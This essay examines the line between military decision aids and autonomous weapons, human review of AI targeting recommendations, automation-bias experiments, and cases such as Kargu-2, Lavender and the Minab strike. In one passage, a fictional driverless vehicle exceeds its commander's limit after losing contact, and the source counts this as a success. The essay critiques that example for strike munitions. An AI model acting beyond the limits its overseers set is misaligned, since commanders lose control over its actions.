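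Elish's argument is in some tension with the claim that an officer can escape blame by following the software. Both could be true, since superiors may forgive an officer who followed the recommendation while the public does not. Blame also does not always fall on the nearest person. The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, for example, looked well beyond the Patriot crew.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that commanders are already responsible for weapons they do not steer. An artillery commander, for example, cannot redirect a shell in flight but is responsible for the decision to fire it. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that a chain of human decisions always leads to the use of an autonomous weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

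The reply shows that a state can always name someone who must explain an attack and accept the consequences, but not that this person deserves moral blame. Blame also depends on what the person could have foreseen. An artillery commander knows roughly where a shell will land, but a commander who uses poorly understood software may not know which objects it will misidentify as launchers.

Responsibility can also lie with whoever created the conditions for the mistake. A commander who knows that a program often errs, and still sets a pace too fast for anyone to check its output, has made a blameworthy choice before any target appears. This narrows the gap in responsibility considerably, but it leaves cases in which everyone took reasonable care and the software failed in a way nobody expected.

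### Hurried decisions without software

Officers in war are rarely rested, well informed and free to think, yet critics of nominal control can seem to compare AI with an ideal officer who is all three. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins with a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. People in that position are also short of time and information, and several people have filtered the reports that reach a headquarters.

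*Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University: "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." She worries that AI makes it easier to feel confident about an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

A recent near miss shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. According to a CNN report that Keating describes, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship during the war with Iran because an analyst using AI had wrongly reported that it carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Military aircraft were already in the air when the error was discovered, but no one had boarded the ship. It is unclear from the account how the analyst used AI.

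Human-only targeting is the proper comparison, so the objection is correct on that point. If analysts without software would have bombed the lorry more often, a decision aid could save farmers even if the reviewers were hurried. But nominal approval is not a safeguard just because humans without software also decide badly, and software can repeat one mistake across hundreds of recommendations. Zhou and Greipl add that AI cannot repair an unlawful targeting policy and may spread the policy's effects faster.

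One can accept that people are fallible without giving up on their judgment. In remarks published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a researcher who has visited American service members around the world calls military processes flawed and wants AI to address those flaws, but also says that "we must demand time for human judgment".

### Whether the standard is too vague

An engineer must know how much time, information and authority "meaningful" control requires before building it into a screen. Official wording gives little guidance on this. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, compares the British phrase "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Hepworth and colleagues report that the UN expert group on autonomous weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

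Vagueness is not an objection specific to meaningful human control, since the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is deliberately vague too. The law of war also relies on vague words such as "excessive" and "feasible", which commanders must apply to particular cases.

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace the standard, but they identify four elements that its existing definitions share: operators must have training and clear information; they must have the means and time to intervene; engineers must have tested the system and found it predictable and reliable; and an accountability framework must cover the system's whole life. The officer with 20 seconds and only a percentage would fail this standard on any reasonable reading.

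Bode would define human control more precisely by stating what each person is there to do. People have variously expected human controllers to keep someone accountable, correct the system, stop it in an emergency, slow decisions down or protect human dignity. These jobs have different requirements. For example, someone correcting the system's output needs independent evidence, while someone stopping it in an emergency needs a working off switch and enough attention to notice the emergency.

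Close cases remain unresolved because none of these authors says how long a review must last or how many requests one officer may handle. No single limit would suit both an incoming missile and a truck that has been parked since morning, so an armed force would have to set limits for each use and justify them.

### Control through command, planning and design

People exercise some control over an attack before anyone sees a target. Engineers decide what counts as a launcher, planners exclude areas around schools, and commanders set the hours in which a weapon may operate. The critics mostly accept this. Bode wants links between users and the people involved at earlier stages, and the AutoPractices Project covers a system's life from before development to retirement.

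Hepworth and colleagues go further and propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They take the term from a 2023 paper by S. Kate Devitt, who suggested that people set a weapon's limits in advance, much as patients leave instructions for future medical care. Hepworth's group bases its version on mission command, a military practice in which a leader states the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the result.

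Under the proposal, a machine could take the subordinate's place. The commander would not watch each action or need a constant radio link. The machine would act within limits that engineers had tested and report back when it reached those limits. Responsibility would rest with the commander and the wider unit, not with one operator.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional rescue in which a driverless vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The vehicle offers the commander three routes. The commander chooses one with some tree cover, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any detour that adds more than 5% to the journey. When dust makes the vehicle more visible, it slows down, which adds 2–3% and needs no approval. Then a fallen tree forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message does not get through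 at first, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander approves the detour when the message arrives, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

This is sensible in the rescue, because waiting by the fallen tree could have killed the soldier and the commander's purpose was clear. The story also shows how command differs from control, because the machine exceeded a limit when it lost contact, and Hepworth and colleagues count this as a success.

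An attack is a harder test. Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to destroy a launcher within one kilometre of the orchard. The munition loses contact and detects a similar truck 70 metres outside the boundary. If it acted as the rescue vehicle did, it could strike because the mission's purpose was to destroy launchers. Under the US directive, it would have to stop or consult an operator.

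Meaningful human command could include the same rule, with some limits treated as absolute whatever the commander's broader purpose. It would then work well for preventing mistakes that people can anticipate, such as attacks outside an agreed area, but it would do less to protect the farmer whose lorry is inside the boundary and looks like a launcher. Preventing that attack requires either software that can recognise the pipes or a person with the time and information to do so.

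## The view that no fixed line separates the two kinds of system

Some writers doubt that any fixed line separates decision aids from autonomous weapons. In their view, "advisory" and "autonomous" describe how people are using a system rather than what kind of system it is. Blanchard and Bruun hold a moderate version of this view. They compare decision aids and autonomous weapons as two categories, but add that a system's function can depend on its configuration, its rules of engagement and the command it operates under. If so, a buyer cannot always tell from a product's specifications which kind of system it is getting.

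### Why the boundary is hard to fix

Autonomy comes in degrees, so a government that draws a line has to choose where on the scale to put it. In 2017, British military doctrine reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". It also stated that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, suspect that Britain chose such a strict definition so that it could say this. Britain has since softened the definition.

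Britain and the United States could agree on everything the Phalanx gun does and still disagree on whether it is an autonomous weapon, because they draw the line in different places. According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Britain told UN talks in 2018 that systems like Phalanx can detect a target from settings their controller has entered, but cannot both detect and select one by their own reasoning. Under the US directive, however, a Phalanx in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

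The same hardware can also move from one category to the other when its settings change, as the Patriot does when its crew switches modes. Lundgren and Wood imagine armed autonomous drones that find enemy positions on a reconnaissance mission, after which their supervisors switch them to a mode that allows strikes. The drones carry the same missiles and software in both modes.

Lundgren and Wood nevertheless think the drones were autonomous weapons all along, because their designers built them to attack by themselves. If the label depended on the mission, regulation would not cover the drones on flights made only for reconnaissance. Conversely, an insurgent who rams a gate with a driverless car is using it as an autonomous weapon, but the car itself is not one. This distinction between what a system is and how someone uses it works well when a system has one clear purpose, but it is less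 helpful for the Patriot, whose designers intended both modes.

Another difficulty is that "selecting" a target can mean choosing a type, a list or an object. Sari describes how NATO narrows its targets in stages. The alliance's political council approves the kinds of target staff may consider. Staff then list candidates, check the intelligence on them, confirm that they are lawful targets and rank them. Just before an attack, the crew confirms the object in front of it is the one on the list.

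In the orchard example, a commander might choose rocket launchers as the type of target, and analysts might list nine trucks that belong to one enemy unit. A loitering munition might then pick out one truck by its outline. The manufacturer and a critic could both be right if one said that people selected the target and the other said that the machine did. Sari concludes that selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon, and that a definition should state which parts of selection people perform and which the system performs.

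Diplomats at the UN talks have run into the same problem. A draft definition from November 2024 covered systems that can "identify and/or select, and engage" a target. The May 2025 draft dropped "identify", and the December 2025 draft restored it as a separate function, joined to the others by "and". Suppose software recognises nine trucks as launchers, an officer picks one, and a munition destroys it. The system has identified and attacked a target but has not selected one, so it could count as autonomous under the first wording but not under the last. Sari finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the talks, from detecting an object to judging it a lawful target.

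Finally, systems that are each advisory or limited can together carry out an attack that no person chose. Suppose an army buys one program that marks likely launchers in drone footage, another that ranks the marks, and a third that matches the top one to an available munition and sends it the coordinates. The munition flies to whatever coordinates it receives. Considered separately, these are three decision aids and an ordinary guided weapon. If an engineer connects them and nobody has to approve the target, they can find and destroy a truck by themselves, including a farmer's lorry mistaken for a launcher.

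A lawyer could treat the whole chain as one autonomous weapon. Sari points out that the UN drafts describe such a weapon as a combination of weapons and "technological components", so the software that chooses the target doesn't have to be inside the munition. But someone first has to notice the chain. Each supplier's description of its own product would be accurate, and the engineer who made the last connection might be the only person who knew what the products did together.

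### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Turkish Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor drone that dives at its target and explodes. A person can fly it, or it can steer itself by analysing its camera images. The dispute over the drone shows how hard it can be for outsiders to establish which mode a crew used.

The allegation that the Kargu-2 drone attacked autonomously comes from the UN report that accompanied the *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). It concerns fighting in 2020, when forces of Libya's UN-recognised government drove the commander Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. The ICRC's legal casebook reproduces the key passage in its entry *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel wrote that drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2 as an example of weapons "programmed to attack targets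 without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

This passage is less definite than it sounds. It attributes the attacks to uncrewed combat aircraft "or" to autonomous weapons, without specifying which hit which convoy. A drone that doesn't require a data link may still have one, and an operator may have been using it. Steve Trimble's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode*, in Aviation Week, adds that a footnote attributed the claim to a single confidential source.

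It is also unclear whether a Kargu-2 killed anyone in these attacks. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that one did. A news article in the ICRC's casebook says Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties", but in the passage that Trimble quotes, the panel used those words about Pantsir air-defence systems.

The drone's state-owned maker, STM, denied the allegation. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, said that an operator has to press a button for the drone to attack, according to The EurAsian Times. But The Independent reported that STM had also advertised a drone that uses machine learning to "select and engage targets", so the denial was about how people use the Kargu-2 rather than what it can do.

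Other Turkish accounts also deny that the drone chose its targets. Anonymous military sources quoted in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021) confirmed that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2 several times. They said it flew itself to the target area, where operators decided whether to strike. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* quotes a Turkish official, Demir, as saying that Turkey has the technology for autonomous attacks but attacks only targets it can identify with complete certainty. Demir also said that people control the flight to the target, which is hard to reconcile with the anonymous sources' account. He was describing the Turkish armed forces' procedures, but the panel was writing about Turkish-backed Libyan government forces.

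Suppose a soldier in one of the convoys saw a Kargu-2 dive at a truck. At least three things could have happened:

- An operator watched the video, chose the truck and approved the attack.
- An operator chose the truck, the link failed, and the drone finished the attack alone.
- The drone matched the truck to a stored description and attacked without anyone choosing it.

Under US policy, the drone would be semi-autonomous in the first two cases and autonomous in the third, but the soldier would see the same dive and explosion in all three. The wreckage might not show which case occurred either. The Russian V2Us recovered without modems could not have had an operator during flight, but a Kargu-2 has to carry a radio for its manual mode even if its crew uses a different mode. Mission settings, a recording of the data link or honest testimony from the crew could show which case occurred, but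 the side accused of the attack controls all of these sources.

Even if the panel was right, the Kargu-2 drone may have done only the last part of target selection. Sari notes that the panel's account does not establish that the drone also developed and validated its targets on board. People could have chosen the type of vehicle and the area beforehand, leaving the drone to choose only the particular vehicle.

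### Alternatives to a single definition

Blanchard and Bruun suggest that the categories may have to be "dynamic or use-case specific", so that a system's category would depend on how people use it. Classifying a system would then mean asking under what conditions it acts as a decision aid or an autonomous weapon, what its hardware and software allow it to do, and who has to authorise each step. STM's advertising for the Kargu-2 partly answers the question about capability. The other two answers depend on what its crews did in Libya, which outsiders do not know.

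Lundgren and Wood would keep a basic definition of an autonomous weapon and add details to suit each purpose. They start from the usual definition, but find it too broad. Read literally, it covers trained combat dogs and even human soldiers. It could also cover a chatbot that picks out foreigners online and sends them propaganda. But it might exclude a weapon that has temporarily broken down, because a broken weapon can't attack anything.

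Their basic definition therefore covers machine-based weapons that, if they work properly, can identify, select and engage targets once activated without human input at the time. Users of the definition would then add whatever matters for their purpose, such as which functions are autonomous, whether the weapon targets people, or whether it can rewrite its own programming. Applied to a munition that hunts rocket launchers, the method could produce definitions like these:

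| Purpose | Detail added to the basic definition | Covers the munition? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban machines that target people | Designed to attack people | No, although it could kill a launcher's crew |
| Ban weapons that change unpredictably | Can rewrite its own programming after launch | Only if it can do this |
| Decide which purchases need senior review | None | Yes |
| Write rules for defending a base | Fixed in place and aimed at incoming weapons | No |

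This approach lets people disagree about one rule without reopening the whole definition. It also gives governments more chances to choose details that exempt their own weapons, much as Lundgren and Wood suspect Britain of doing. They ask everyone involved to be open about their political aims, but they have no way to enforce this. Their basic definition also leaves "select" unexplained, so each version would still have to specify whether it means choosing a type, a list or an object.

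*Stop Saying "AI"*, which shares an author with that paper, recommends talking about particular systems instead of "military AI", because an objection to one system may not apply to another. One example is Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that offered its services to Ukraine and says it has collected 2 billion pictures from Russian social media. Wood and colleagues question whether collecting pictures this way is legal and how reliable the software is. The question about reliability also applies to a program that looks for tanks in satellite images, but the legal question about collecting people's photographs does not.

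Specifying the system helps, but it does not establish how someone used it. Wood and colleagues choose to focus on systems, but acknowledge that the context and limits of use usually matter more in deciding what is permissible. The Kargu-2 dispute was about one drone in one campaign, and identifying the drone did not reveal which mode its crew had used.

### When a line is useful despite borderline cases

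A line can be useful even when some cases are borderline. Many countries let people vote from the age of 18, although nobody matures overnight. Any age from 16 to 21 might be defensible, but a fixed age works because officials can check a date of birth instead of judging each person's maturity.

A line can also apply to how a machine is used instead of to the machine itself. A speed limit applies to how someone drives, and the same car can go from under the limit to over it within seconds. Police can still enforce the limit because they can measure speed. The claim that "autonomous" describes a use is therefore an objection to drawing a line only if nobody can find out how the system was used.

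An armed force can often check whether its own crews followed the rules by recording every change of weapon mode and every approval. Outsiders without those records may be unable to, as the Libyan case shows. The same line could therefore work as an internal rule but fail as a way for one state to check on another.

A state could avoid relying on such records by classifying weapons by what they can do. The US directive does this when it treats a weapon with both modes as autonomous for the purpose of senior approval. On that basis, the Kargu-2 would be an autonomous weapon if its autonomous mode works as STM advertised, whatever happened in Libya. But people could then learn little about any particular attack from the label, because it would also apply to a Kargu-2 that an operator flew into a tank by hand. Outsiders would still need a way to inspect the software.

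Better wording can solve only some of the problems with the boundary. Governments could agree on a level of autonomy and on what "selecting" means, just as they agree on a voting age. But someone would still have to record how a crew set its weapon or which programs an engineer connected, because wording can't establish facts about a particular operation.

### Whether the public sees a difference

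Most people have never used either kind of system, but they may still see a moral difference between software that advises and a weapon that kills without human approval. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, studied this in an online survey in January 2026. They surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The uses varied in whether they involved lethal force and in how much they left to the machine:

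| | Decision support | "Human in the loop" | Autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for future air strikes | Suggest ways to attack during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

In every country, people on average supported the three non-lethal uses more than the three lethal ones, and the gap was larger in Europe than in China and Taiwan. Support also fell as automation increased, and the drop from "human in the loop" to autonomous was larger for lethal uses. The autonomous lethal system had the lowest support in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89.

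Of the attitudes the researchers measured, the belief that AI benefits society was the strongest predictor of support. Each extra point on that scale went with 0.45 points more support for the six uses taken together, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of willingness to use military force. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no connection with support for the six uses as a group, but it predicted lower support for the autonomous lethal system. Many people who object to autonomous killing therefore seem to accept other military uses of AI.

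The survey is limited as evidence about the boundary because it used only one example of each combination, so some of the differences may come from the examples themselves. Rescuing people by a safe route, for instance, may appeal to respondents for reasons unrelated to automation. The autonomous lethal example was also a defence system, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions would be even more closely linked to people's ratings of an offensive weapon.

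The survey also left out the cases that are hardest to classify. Its lethal "human in the loop" example only makes suggestions, so it is a decision aid, not a weapon that needs approval to fire. The large drop in support is therefore between software that advises and a system that kills without human intervention. Respondents did not rate a weapon that needs approval to fire, or one that fires unless a person stops it, so we don't know which side of the line they would put a Patriot in automatic mode on.

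## Whether human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Much of the disagreement over human approval is about how often reviewers notice that a machine's recommendation is wrong. Approval is a strong safeguard if reviewers catch most mistakes, but if they catch hardly any, a decision aid that requires approval will hit almost as many wrong targets as an autonomous weapon running the same software.

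Automation bias is one reason reviewers miss mistakes. It can lead to an error of commission, which means acting on bad advice, as when an officer approves a strike on a farmer's lorry because the screen labels it a rocket launcher. It can also lead to an error of omission, as when an officer overlooks a real launcher because the software did not flag it.

The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that the machine is reliable. An officer who distrusts the software might refuse to strike a launcher it has correctly identified, and the launcher might fire on a town that night.

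### How many errors get through

Suppose a decision aid recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the errors approve 20 wrong targets. If they catch only 20%, they approve 80.

Reviewers may also reject valid targets. If they reject a share *f* of the 900 valid recommendations, the force loses 900 × *f* targets it wanted to hit.

| Wrong targets caught (*c*) | Valid targets rejected (*f*) | Wrong approvals | Valid targets lost | Share of approvals that are wrong |
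|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 20 | 0 | 2.2% |
| 80% | 20% | 20 | 180 | 2.7% |
| 20% | 0% | 80 | 0 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 80 | 180 | 10% |

If reviewers reject one in five of the software's recommendations at random, the targets they approve will be wrong just as often as the targets it proposed. Skeptical reviewers lower the error rate only if they reject a larger share of the wrong recommendations than of the right ones.

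The rate at which human reviewers approve a machine's recommendations does not measure how many of its errors they catch. Suppose a machine recommends 1,000 targets and 100 of them are mistakes. Reviewers who reject 80 of the mistakes and no valid targets approve 92% of the recommendations. Reviewers who reject 20 of the mistakes and 60 valid targets also approve 92%, but they let through 80 mistakes instead of 20.

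The number of wrong targets that reviewers approve also depends on how many targets are recommended. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) contrasts a human-led process that might find 100 targets a year with software that could generate 50 a day. If 10% of the targets were wrong in both cases and reviewers caught 80% of the errors, they would approve two wrong targets a year from the human-led process and 365 from the software.

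More accurate software sends reviewers fewer mistakes. If only 1% of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, reviewers who caught nothing would approve ten wrong targets, fewer than careful reviewers let through when 10% are wrong. However, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If months of good advice had lowered *c* to 20%, and enemy decoys then pushed the software's error rate back up to 10%, reviewers would approve 80 wrong targets before anyone realised that conditions had changed.

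No public figures appear to exist for *c* or *f* for any system used in combat. The evidence comes from experiments and from a few cases that went badly enough to attract investigators or journalists.

### Experiments with civilians

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw an aircraft with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds to decide, from the shape of its wings and tail, whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

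People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a little more switched 25% of the time, and those with the most switched 16% of the time. Horowitz and Kahn think people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI.

These figures measure reliance on advice rather than mistakes, since switching after good advice is correct. They also do not show a general preference for machines. People followed the human more often than the AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in testing.

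*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much heavier reliance on a machine. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which group it showed. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

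The robot gave random advice and had told participants that it could make mistakes. When it disagreed with them, the 135 people in the first experiment still reversed their judgment 58.3% of the time, and the 423 in the second did so 67.3% of the time. Participants' first answers were correct 72.1% of the time in the first experiment and 65.0% in the second, but after the robot disagreed, accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%.

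Holbrook and colleagues found that uncertain people defer heavily to a machine that contradicts them. Their experiments did not include a human adviser for comparison, so the results do not show whether these people would have deferred less to a person.

### Experiments with military personnel

Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. After adjustment for age, sex, practice scores, and background and beliefs about AI, cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

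This is encouraging for supporters of human review, but the researchers counted only cadets who switched to a wrong answer. They left out those who had already made the same mistake as the machine, so the result doesn't mean that the cadets caught 92% of the machine's errors.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure is probably misleading. It is a share of all trials with AI advice, and the advice was right in only about half of them, so if the figure measured only rejected advice, cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The measure counts anyone who kept their first answer, so it seems to include people who were right from the start and had nothing to change.

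In the largest experiment with military personnel, Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross tested 2,015 Israeli personnel using a replica of a real targeting aid. Schneier (2026) quotes the abstract of their study, *Black Box Warfare*, in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

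The Israeli result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically trust machines, but weaker evidence that they catch errors. Someone who trusts software less than people may reject both its good and bad recommendations, like the reviewers who turn down one target in five at random.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed officer cadets in Australia video clips of a person carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone towards a group of soldiers. The cadets had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels of the kind an AI might add, some had incorrect labels and some had none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of the first 54 cadets.

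The researchers suspected that the labels had made no difference because the clips were too clear, so they darkened and blurred the clips for another 27 cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. With only 27 people, the second experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Cadets also remained very confident when they were wrong. Many of their mistakes involved a camera with an unusual shape, and the labels could not correct these mistakes because the cadets ignored them.

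People may rely on a machine mainly when they have little evidence of their own, which would help reconcile the experiments. The Australian cadets could watch the person and see what they were carrying. Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol, and those who deferred to the robot had been less confident in their first answer than those who did not. An officer reviewing a name on a list of suspected fighters is more like Holbrook's participants, because the screen may show nothing that would let the officer judge independently.

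### How far the experiments apply to real targeting

Simulations with civilians can show that a tendency exists and that certain conditions strengthen or weaken it, but not how often a trained targeting team makes mistakes. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not meant to resemble real military procedures, and they call for studies with people who have relevant expertise.

Cadets and serving personnel are closer to the people who would do the work, but the experiments on them also differ from operations in ways that affect the results. In the aircraft and robot experiments, participants committed to an answer before they received any advice. An officer who uses a decision aid usually sees the recommendation first, which may make it harder to form an independent view. The advice in these experiments was also wrong about half the time, whereas a reviewer in operations may see hundreds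 of good recommendations before a bad one.

These participants also did not work twelve-hour shifts for a commander who wanted more targets. Such fatigue and pressure could make people less careful, although real consequences could make them more careful.

People's accounts of their own trust are a poor substitute for observing their decisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in a military ethical dilemma, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No one who received the robot's advice described following it blindly. But few people would describe themselves that way, and Holbrook's participants may have thought they were still judging for themselves when they reversed their answers.

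### Patriot crews and the USS Vincennes

Of the two Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 often cited as examples of automation bias, only the loss of the British Tornado clearly involved a person who accepted bad advice. In the loss of the American F/A-18, nobody reviewed and approved a recommendation.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as "a complicated cascade of simultaneous human and machine failures". The crew's training to trust the system may have contributed to the Tornado's destruction as much as any natural human tendency to trust it.

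The crew of the USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake when it shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An order to trust the computer less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have prevented the Vincennes crew's mistake.

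### Lavender, Gospel and Where's Daddy

The best-known claims about hurried review come from a 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, which interviewed six unnamed intelligence officers about the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender marked people as suspected fighters, Gospel proposed buildings to attack, and Where's Daddy alerted operators when a marked person came home. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a person Lavender marked, mainly to check that the target was a man, although the army knew about 10% of the marks were wrong.

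A check of this kind would catch the error if the software had mistaken a woman for a male fighter, but not if it had mistaken a man for a fighter because he had the same name or had inherited the fighter's old phone. For mistakes of the second kind, *c* would be close to zero however conscientious the reviewer was.

Responsible Statecraft adds that officers could accept up to 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative. Many civilians could therefore die even when the Lavender software had identified the right person, and checking its accuracy would not prevent those deaths.

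The army disputes the account. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2026), its spokesperson denied to the two outlets that a kill list existed. The army has described Lavender as a database that helps analysts cross-reference intelligence. Kahn and colleagues also call the early reports of decisions within seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they attribute how Lavender was used to the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

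If commanders accept weaker evidence that someone is a fighter, more civilians end up on the target list before any reviewer sees it. A reviewer who applied the commanders' standard perfectly would still approve many of them. More careful review would help little unless reviewers could also question the standard.

The number of targets alone did not make 20-second reviews necessary. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, says Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks. Reviewing them all would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 6,200 hours at ten minutes each. Working six hours a day, 100 officers could finish the ten-minute reviews in less than two weeks. Ten minutes might not have been enough either, but if the reports are right, someone chose to give reviewers much less time.

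The review times and the error rate come from anonymous testimony, and Israel has not published records that would confirm or refute them. The experiment with Israeli personnel doesn't settle the matter, because people who are wary of software in a calm test could still approve its recommendations quickly in a unit that expects them to keep up.

### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

The United States used AI-assisted targeting on a large scale in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Senior American officials said that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

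On that day, at least one American missile hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school was on the same block as buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which Just Security considers a lawful target.

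The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible for the strike on the school. The school building had once been part of the neighbouring base, and officers at Central Command had created the coordinates for the strike using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

Several people or systems could have caught the mistake. An analyst had recorded changes at the site in 2019, but The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, says the analyst's software was not linked to the official target database. More recent satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Reviewers who had only the old data would have had little reason to suspect that the site was a school.

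The targeting platform itself may have warned officials to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had, for reasons of "expediency", ignored repeated alerts to do so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the officials did not simply trust the machine too much, because they disregarded its warnings.

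Other officials do put part of the blame on excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarises a September Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review told Bloomberg that old intelligence, old satellite pictures, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed to the strike. EconoTimes adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Semafor's sources, however, said in March that people, not AI, were to blame.

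These accounts are compatible. Maven could have recommended the site because its data still described a naval building, and staff under pressure could have accepted the recommendation without looking at a new picture. But the public evidence does not establish how much any reviewer relied on Maven. The Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the administration had released no findings after more than 120 days, and the inquiry was still unpublished in late October. The retired general David Petraeus said that month that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have had no way to discover the mistake.

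One strike also cannot show whether AI made American targeting better or worse overall. That would require comparing errors in strikes with and without AI, and the military may not have the records. A spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

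### Whether training, time, warnings or a second reviewer would help

The West Point result is the best evidence that training helps, since cadets study military technology and responsible use of AI. Cadets also took into account how well tested the adviser was, changing their answers in 8.5% of cases when it had supposedly been tested extensively and in 4.6% when it was supposedly still in testing. Comparable civilians barely distinguished between the two.

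But the cadets weren't assigned to West Point at random. They scored 77% in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the civilians, and they took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences but acknowledge that they can't prove training caused the result. A short course might even do harm, because in the nine-country survey, people with a little background in AI relied on it more than people with almost none.

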